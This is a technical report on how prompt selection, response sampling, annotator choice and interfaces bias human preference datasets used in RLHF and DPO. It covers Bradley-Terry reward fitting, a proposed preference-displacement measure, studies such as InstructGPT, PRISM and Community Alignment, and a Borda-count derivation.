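# Bias in human preference datasets: how prompt selection, task queues, interfaces, pay and safety filtering change what AI models learn

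## How human comparisons become training data for a model

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two or more responses to it and a person's choice or ranking among them. AI developers use these datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or a kind tone. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on the intuition that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert (2026) puts this intuition near the centre of the field in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

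Annotators, whom many papers call raters or labelers, are the paid or unpaid people who judge the responses. Their choices stand in for what people want. But a developer decides which prompts annotators see, which responses they compare, who gets which task, and what behavior the interface and pay encourage. Any of these decisions can skew the recorded preferences away from those the developer meant to capture, and the model can learn that bias in training.

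OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that later systems followed. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors next ranked the resulting models' outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The judgements of a few dozen people can therefore greatly affect how a model behaves.

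### One comparison

In February 2025 Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, asked two leading models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in regular rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the fish's supposed three-second memory. Neither is correct or incorrect, so a developer would need a person to choose between them.

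Suppose an annotator prefers the rhyming poem. The annotator may have used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale that forces a choice, as in Anthropic's early work on Claude. Developers usually reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so slight and strong preferences produce the same record. That record is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing response. If the annotator ranks four poems instead, the ranking gives six such pairs. "Winning" means only that the annotator preferred that response to the alternative shown, so both poems could be bad.

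### From choices to a reward

To turn choices into numbers, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$. The function $r(x,y)$ gives each response a reward, a single number for how good it is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The difference in reward equals the log-odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between $y_1$'s chance of winning and its chance of losing. Because the formula uses only this difference,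 adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

Nobody observes $r$ directly. Developers estimate it with a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one score, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. They choose the weights that minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

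Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its records. The loss is small when the reward model scores winners well above losers. If a hundred annotators compare the two goldfish poems and 70 choose the rhyming one, the loss on those records is lowest when the rhyming poem scores $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85, higher than the other. The fitted gap matches the log-odds of the recorded choices, whatever influenced those choices. In practice, most pairs get far fewer than a hundred judgements, so the reward model has to generalise from similar text.

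The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a stable reward lies behind people's choices. Lambert doubts this because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when comparisons are complex, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single score also reflects the annotator's culture and the interface, as well as the quality of the text. Lambert still considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and developers continue to use it. It is best read as a way of summarising recorded choices, so anything that influenced those choices also affects the summary.

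### From the reward to a trained model

The language model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Developers start from a fixed copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

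The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is where training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy generates, and it equals zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only for text similar to the responses it learned from, and because the policy may otherwise end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

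Developers usually optimize this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the penalty is subtracted from each score. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with high resulting scores more likely.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They began from a known result, that the policy which maximises the objective for a reward $r$ has an exact form:

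$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. In the goldfish example, where the reward gap is 0.85, the best policy multiplies the odds of the rhyming poem against the other by about 2.3 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 5.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

$Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the equation can be solved for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, each response therefore has an implicit reward, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y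 \mid x)\big)$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the implicit rewards of winner and loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of each score. Training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO trains only on existing responses, whereas PPO generates new ones and relies on the reward model to score them well. Both methods start from the same human choices, so switching algorithms does not correct a skewed dataset.

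### Four points at which bias can enter

Four choices produce every record: a prompt $x$, a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, an annotator $a$, and a label $\ell$ that the annotator gives under some interface and working conditions $c$. The probability of a given record is their product:

$$p(x,y_1,y_2,a,\ell) = p(x)\;\, p(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\, p(a\mid x,y_1,y_2)\;\, p(\ell\mid x,y_1,y_2,a;\,c)$$

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's Playground website. The team excluded data from customers who had built the models into working products, capped each user at 200 prompts, and filtered out personal information. The responses came mostly from models at the imitation stage, with some from models already trained with PPO. The annotators were contractors who had passed a screening test and followed pages of written guidance on ranking outputs.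 Changing any of these decisions would have produced a different dataset, even with the same forty people. Where the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices imperfectly, the fitted rewards also depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

Labeling instructions vary widely between projects. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many annotation protocols underspecify the judging criteria, especially with expert annotators, and leave the reward model to infer them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, for which researchers explicitly asked annotators to follow their own opinion rather than an outside rubric. The same annotator might well choose the loose, playful goldfish poem under that instruction and the rhyming one under a rubric that rewards form.

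Selection bias comes from which prompts, responses or annotators enter the dataset. Measurement bias comes from how a developer elicits a judgement once those are fixed. The two need different remedies, and reweighting is an example. If young annotators are over-represented, a developer can give their records less weight, as long as the dataset includes enough older annotators. But if the interface nudges every annotator towards the longer answer, reweighting annotators won't help. Some factors cause both biases. Low pay, for example, can change who takes the work and how long they spend on each task.

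Random error is the variation between repeated runs of the same collection, and it shrinks as the number of judgements grows. If 70% of the relevant people prefer the rhyming poem, the share in a hundred independent judgements will typically be within about five percentage points of that figure, and the share in ten thousand within about half a point. Bias stays the same size however many records the developer collects, so a larger dataset only makes the wrong figure look more precise.

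Errors from careless clicking do not fully average out, even though they look random. Suppose one annotator in ten presses the wrong button, regardless of which poem they like. If 70% of annotators truly prefer one poem, the expected recorded share is 66%, and collecting more data will not correct this. Such errors pull recorded preferences towards an even split, so they count as measurement bias.

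### Preference displacement

To compare biases from such different causes, it helps to have one scale. Preference displacement is the gap, in log-odds, between the preference a dataset records and the preference that the target population would express under a stated reference procedure:

$$\Delta(x;y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{rec}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{rec}}} \;-\; \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{target}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{target}}}$$

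Here $p_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in the recorded data, and $p_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the same probability in the target population. If 70% of recorded choices favour the rhyming poem and 55% of the target population would favour it, the log-odds are about 0.85 and 0.20, so the displacement is about 0.65 towards the rhyming poem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences in reward, so a reward model that fits the recorded data perfectly will overstate the rhyming poem's advantage by the same amount.

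This working definition of displacement is not an established measure, and it cannot be applied until the dataset's builder declares a target. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader idea of "human values". If the target is those labelers working under those instructions, displacement is close to zero by construction. If the target is everyone who uses the product, it could be large. Ouyang and colleagues also found that labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as those who had. This is some evidence that other hired labelers would share the preference, but little evidence that the public would.

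The definition is also hard to apply. A single choice is not enough to estimate log-odds, so developers need repeated judgements of the same pair or a statistical model that pools many pairs. They need some evidence from the target population too, which they often lack.

Preference displacement is different from likelihood displacement, which can occur during DPO training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses "likelihood displacement" for cases where the DPO loss falls as intended but the average log-probability of the preferred responses also falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so both can become less likely while other responses become more likely. It can happen even when nothing is wrong with the human choices. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes"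 often rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on preferences for refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect "probability displacement". Lambert calls it "preference displacement", but this report uses that term in the different sense defined above.

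### Human preference data in 2026

Language models can now do much of the judging themselves, and Lambert reports that AI-made preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has contractors rate replies to real ChatGPT prompts, and that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document, obtained by Cox, that puts the workforce on some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted by ConductAtlas, mentions platform workers who help improve its models through "preference selection".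 Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material it used in the later stages of training Gemini.

Much less is public about how companies collect these data. Lambert describes collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process and finds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. One reason is that data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from releasing what they buy. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Companies can also name the data they use without explaining how they collected it. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google zero for disclosing its data acquisition methods, even though Google's answer mentioned human preference data.

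Some standalone research datasets are better documented. *CoVal*, which OpenAI researchers released in January 2026 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), pairs contested prompts with explicit rubrics, so that others can examine why a crowd preferred a response as well as which one it chose. The account of Community Alignment gives the exact instructions, the hourly rates ($28 to $90) and the number of annotators (3,603 across the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most prolific completed 249, so readers can begin to assess how much a few busy people shaped the result.

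## Choosing the prompts that annotators see

Every comparison starts with a prompt, so the choice of prompts determines which situations a preference dataset covers and how much each one counts. Lambert notes that prompts also determine the mix of topics in later training. If a developer wants to represent the typical message, someone who sends a hundred messages a day should count a hundred times as much as someone who sends one, but the two should count equally if the aim is to represent the typical person.

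### Where prompts come from

Product traffic means the prompts that people type into a working system. It reflects real needs, but only those of current users, and heavy users contribute the most prompts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages sent to the consumer versions of ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, so a dataset that mirrored this traffic would lean towards the needs of young adults.

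Traffic also differs between products and changes over time. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of work-related conversations with Claude concern programming. On ChatGPT, work fell from 47% of messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later, mainly because existing users changed what they asked for. A prompt set from 2024 would therefore have overstated the share of work requests by 2025. The ChatGPT sample also leaves out users on business plans, minors and users who had opted out of model training, and this last group is missing from training data too.

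Real conversations also contain many messages that only make sense as replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts user messages by purpose and finds that about 27% explain what was wrong with the model's answer and ask it to try again. After the fifth turn, that share rises to 83%. A developer who keeps only opening prompts loses nearly all of these corrections.

Annotators can also write the prompts themselves. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies build their training data, infers that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote prompts on the spot for the company's 2022 dataset, HH-RLHF, and finds no information about Anthropic's later practice. This method lets a developer collect prompts before it has users and control what they cover. However, it over-represents people who take paid online work and the topics that come to mind during a paid session, when few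 of them are dealing with a real problem such as a broken program or a difficult letter.

One advantage of this source is that the person judging the response knows what the prompt meant, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had to guess the intentions of strangers. But Lambert describes an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should judge answers to their own prompts at all. They may favour responses that agree with them.

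On volunteer sites, users supply both the prompts and the judgements. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe Arena's users as a narrow community and their prompts as mostly coding and other practical tasks. Such sites over-represent people interested enough in AI to test models in their spare time. Site rules also affect which prompts are used. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, used a lottery to choose which submitted prompts to extend into conversations.

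Finally, a developer can have a language model write prompts, or add machine-generated constraints to existing ones. Lambert gives the example of a request for a goldfish poem with an added rule that every sentence must start with the letter g. Synthetic prompts are cheap and expose no customer's data. They over-represent the needs the developer thought to ask for, the subjects the model produces most readily, and tasks that a program can check.

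### How OpenAI gathered prompts for InstructGPT

OpenAI's 2022 project combined two of these sources, contractors and customers. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to write prompts. These included arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on use cases that people had described when applying for access. The team trained the first InstructGPT model on these prompts and then collected more from customers who used it in the Playground. Customers supplied about 80% of the reward model's training prompts, and contractors supplied the rest. The prompts for the PPO stage all came from customers.

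The contractors sorted the customer prompts by use. Generating text, such as stories and advertisements, accounted for 45.6% of them, open questions for 12.4%, brainstorming for 11.2%, chat for 8.4%, rewriting for 6.6% and summarization for 4.2%. The rest were classification (3.5%), questions about a supplied text (2.6%), extracting information (1.9%) and other uses (3.5%). More than 96% of the dataset was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these customers did not represent all users of language models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks.

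When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that this fault arose because the training set had too few prompts with false premises, but they did not test that explanation.

OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks. Such collections favour classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customer use, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. On customer prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN model's outputs to those of OpenAI's own imitation-trained model 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. The example answers also differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt mix.

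### How cleaning changes the mix

Developers rarely use prompts exactly as they arrive. Removing duplicates shifts weight from common requests to rare ones. If ten thousand people ask how to reset a router and one person asks about medieval glazing, a deduplicated dataset may hold one prompt on each topic. That suits a developer who wants to cover many tasks, but it understates how often people need help with routers.

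The method used to find duplicate prompts also affects which ones annotators see. The InstructGPT team looked for prompts that shared a long opening passage. Many chat prompts of that period began with the same standard description of a friendly AI assistant and differed only afterwards, so the rule probably removed some distinct conversations. It would also have missed prompts that asked the same question in different words.

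Capping the number of prompts per user brings a dataset closer to giving each person, rather than each message, equal weight. InstructGPT's cap was 200, but the average customer contributed 5.35 prompts to the reward model's training set, so a customer at the cap would have counted 37 times as much as the average one. The paper describes the cap as per user in one place and as roughly per organization in another. The difference matters because a cap per organization gives a company with hundreds of staff the same maximum as a single hobbyist.

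Removing personal data protects users, but it probably affects some topics more than others. Names, addresses and employers appear far more often in CVs, private emails and accounts of family disputes than in questions about algebra. If the developer deletes every prompt that contains such details, the dataset will have fewer prompts of these kinds. Replacing the details with placeholders keeps more of these prompts. Removing unsafe prompts also changes the mix of prompts, as a later section explains.

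### Selecting hard or uncertain prompts

Human judgements are expensive, so some developers try to spend them on the prompts from which a model will learn most. This approach is called active selection. One version, which Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) test in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, has the current model write $M$ responses to each prompt and then estimates how spread out its answers are:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

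$H(x)$ is the entropy of the model's answers to prompt $x$, and $y^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th response. The developer keeps the prompts with the highest scores. If the model gives a one-word answer with probability 0.95, the score is about 0.05. If it writes a 60-word poem and gives each word a probability of about 0.37, the score is about 60. Without a correction for length, this rule therefore selects long, open-ended requests over short factual questions.

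*CoAct* (2026) describes another version, which selects prompts where the model's predicted preference between two responses is closest to even. This favours contested questions and near-ties, on which annotators probably disagree most. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such uncertainty-based methods with margin-based ones, which choose comparisons where one response is clearly better. The two approaches would produce quite different datasets from the same pool.

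The benefits of active selection are doubtful. Oh and colleagues compared it with random selection on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps generating new responses for labelling, with AI judges instead of human annotators. Their active method chose high-entropy prompts and then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. With the same number of labels, it gave no consistent improvement over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when training on harmlessness data. Under one judge, the model's average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 points with random selection, with wide variation between runs, but barely changed with active selection.

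*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, with comparable or better performance from as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. But its method selects which responses to compare, not which prompts to use. Current evidence gives developers little reason to stop sampling prompts at random from the target, at least with small models, and random sampling preserves the target's mix of prompts.

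### What PRISM found about topic choice

PRISM takes a different approach and asks people for particular kinds of conversation. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each participant for six conversations, two of each type:

- **Unguided:** talk about anything.
- **Values-guided:** talk about something important to you or that reflects your values, such as work, religion or family.
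- **Controversy-guided:** talk about something on which people in your community, culture or country would disagree.

A single sentence of instruction can change which topics a dataset covers. Participants chose a conversation type before writing their opening prompt. Grouping similar openings by computer produced 22 topics covering 70% of the prompts. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. Those under the values instruction were more often about relationships, job searches and religion, and those under the controversy instruction about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Climate change was the only topic without a significant link to conversation type.

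Identity had a smaller effect. After allowing for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked more about abortion than participants from any other region. Yet 84% of the small groups of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

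The conversation type also changed which models people liked. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This is better evidence about the effect of prompts than most comparisons between datasets, because the same people took part in every condition. It is still not a clean experiment, because participants wrote their own prompts and each saw only some of the models.

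PRISM's equal split is a design choice that gives researchers enough data on disagreements that would be rare in ordinary traffic. It therefore doesn't show how often people discuss controversies. The sample is still skewed towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it wrote in English.

### How current datasets differ

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open datasets for DPO, some labelled by humans and others by AI, using a language model to classify every prompt. Information seeking made up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, but 37% of ORPO, where another 29% was mathematics. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming prompts. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2–6% of the general datasets. The classifier rated over 75% of prompts as good or excellent in four of the datasets, but rated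 35% of HelpSteer's as average or worse.

The researchers also checked the labels against a separate reward model, which scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs in the four general datasets. The remaining pairs are not all labelling errors, since the reward model makes mistakes and some responses were nearly identical.

Filtering for quality also skewed the mix of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues pooled the five datasets and kept well-written prompts that were not very easy and whose labels matched the reward model. Information seeking made up 28.5% of the result, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, the largest source. (Another count in the same paper puts TuluDPO's share at 38%, which would make the drop smaller.) Pooling the datasets caused part of the change. The filtered set did worse than TuluDPO on an instruction-following test. The team then added mathematics and coding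 examples, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning examples with prompts of only average quality, and the final mixture beat TuluDPO on that test. Poorly written prompts can be worth keeping when they represent a common need.

Datasets also differ in the preferences they record. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that a flippant joke raised a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena but hurt in PRISM. They warn that developers who mix such datasets may train on contradictory signals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found a preference for politeness in the PRISM and MultiPref datasets, but essentially none in Arena's data.

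The prompts, annotators and responses all differ between the datasets, so we can't attribute these reversals to the prompts alone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that, among conversations where users make claims, those in HH-RLHF are mostly about factual matters, while Community Alignment has relatively more about morality, relationships and how users see themselves.

### A worked example

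To isolate the effect of the prompt mix, suppose that a company's chatbot can answer in a warm or plain style, and that the company collects many of its comparisons from volunteers who like to test code.

| Context | Share of deployment | Share of dataset | Warm style wins | Log-odds for warm style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60% | 30% | 55% | +0.20 |
| Coding | 30% | 65% | 35% | −0.62 |
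| Emotional support | 10% | 5% | 80% | +1.39 |

To find the overall win rate, multiply each context's win rate by its share and add the results:

$$\text{Deployment: } 0.60(0.55)+0.30(0.35)+0.10(0.80)=0.515$$

$$\text{Dataset: } 0.30(0.55)+0.65(0.35)+0.05(0.80)=0.4325$$

The warm style's pooled win rate falls from 51.5% to 43.3%, so it now loses most comparisons, even though every annotator answered exactly as the target population would have. Its log-odds fall from +0.06 to −0.27, which is a preference displacement of −0.33 when that measure is applied to a style across all prompts.

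Pooled figures can overstate the damage, however, because the displacement within each context is zero. A reward model that separated the three contexts perfectly would learn +0.20, −0.62 and +1.39 from either mix, and would favour warmth in the right contexts. A skewed mix does harm when the model shares parameters between contexts, or when one context has too little data.

Shared parameters are the weights that a model uses for more than one kind of prompt. At one extreme, a reward model with a single number for warmth would learn −0.27 and penalise warm replies everywhere, even in emotional support, where people prefer them four to one. Real models fall somewhere between this and learning each kind of prompt completely separately. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model only on code preferences, its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, fell from 55.0% to 45.1%.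 A Qwen model trained on the same data barely changed, going from 59.2% to 59.6%. These scores measure ability rather than style, but they suggest that how much training on one kind of prompt affects others depends heavily on the model.

Community Alignment contains a subtler risk of this kind. Movva and colleagues found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggested that this happened because sustainability had nothing to do with most of the prompts. The annotators' choices were reasonable for those prompts, but a reward model that applied the same penalty to a question about home insulation, where sustainability is relevant, would be wrong.

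Even without spillover, preferences are harder to estimate for a topic with few comparisons. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the skewed dataset has 50 about emotional support, while a proportional one would have 100. This raises the typical sampling error in the warm style's win rate from 4 percentage points to nearly 6. Those 50 comparisons also need to cover grief, loneliness, family arguments and every other emotional problem people bring to a chatbot. Reweighting, which a later section covers, can restore the topic's share but doesn't add the missing conversations.

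## Choosing which responses are compared

Annotators compare at least two responses to each prompt, and those responses limit which preferences the dataset can record. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the dataset will not record this difference, however many people take part.

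The mix of responses also affects how a reward model ranks the responses that annotators do see. When annotators disagree, showing one response more often can reverse the model's ranking of two others. This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake and the developer collects unlimited data.

### Where the responses come from

The simplest method is to sample several answers from the model being trained and have people compare them. A setting called temperature controls how random each word choice is. These comparisons show which of the model's typical answers people prefer, but not how people would judge answers it rarely writes.

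Sampling responses from several models adds variety in style and ability, but makes it harder to tell what annotators liked. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sampled responses to 60,000 prompts from two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and found consistent differences in style, such as more emojis from Gemma. An annotator who picks Gemma's response may like the content or the emojis, and comparisons between these two models alone can't fully separate the two. Some datasets always mark the stronger model's response as the winner, without comparing the responses themselves. Those labels only reflect a ranking of the models, and DPO does poorly on them.

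Developers can also reuse responses from earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI similarly mixed outputs from imitation-trained and PPO-trained models. An old checkpoint makes mistakes that the current model no longer makes, so these pairs are useful for confirming that people dislike those mistakes. They provide less information about preferences between two good answers, and that information matters more as the model improves.

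Human-written responses can include opinions, jokes and personal experience that models seldom produce. *CommunityBench* (2026) takes its candidate responses from Reddit comments, removing near-duplicates and then picking comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone. However, two people's comments differ in many ways at once, and the model in training may never write anything like either of them. A preference between the two may therefore be weak evidence of which of the model's own answers is better.

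### Asking for different values

Adding more models does not necessarily add more points of view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations. Each prompt had a balanced response, two that reflected opposite values, and a default answer from a Llama model. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries to choose among the four.

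The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

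Averaged across models, a set of four responses sampled from one model in the ordinary way contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the wording more random, had no consistent effect on these rates.

To fix this, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, in which a response is less likely to be added to a set that already includes a similar one. They asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. In training experiments, four alignment methods learned all four kinds of value better from these sets than from PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. The researchers then used this method to collect the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment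 dataset.

This is strong evidence that ordinary sampling misses common preferences, although the GPT-4o judge that classified the models' responses agreed with the hand-made labels only 80–91% of the time. A drawback of the remedy is that it changes the pair-sampling distribution, the probabilities with which responses enter a comparison, so annotators spend more of their time on answers that the model would rarely give.

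### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when its input omits information that affects people's choices. They call this information hidden context, and a common example is the annotator's identity. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income users, who would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

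They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Their proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restate the result for any distribution over pairs.

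The derivation takes only a few steps. Fix one prompt, and suppose that the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution $\mu$. Each annotator $a$ has their own rewards $r_a$ and follows the Bradley-Terry model. A randomly chosen annotator then prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$p(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_a\big[\sigma\big(r_a(y)-r_a(y')\big)\big]$$

With unlimited data, the reward model's loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

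$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,\,y'} \mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,p(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

Now adjust the reward of a single response $y$ and hold the others fixed. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \mu(y)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) - p(y\succ y')\Big]$$

At the best-fitting rewards $\hat r$, this slope is zero for every response, which gives

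$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) \;=\; \sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,p(y\succ y')$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $y$. The right side is $y$'s actual average win rate against alternatives drawn from $\mu$, which is its normalised Borda count. The left side equals $F(\hat r(y))$, where $F(t)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma(t-\hat r(y'))$. $F$ is the same for every response and rises with $t$ because $\sigma$ does, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward.

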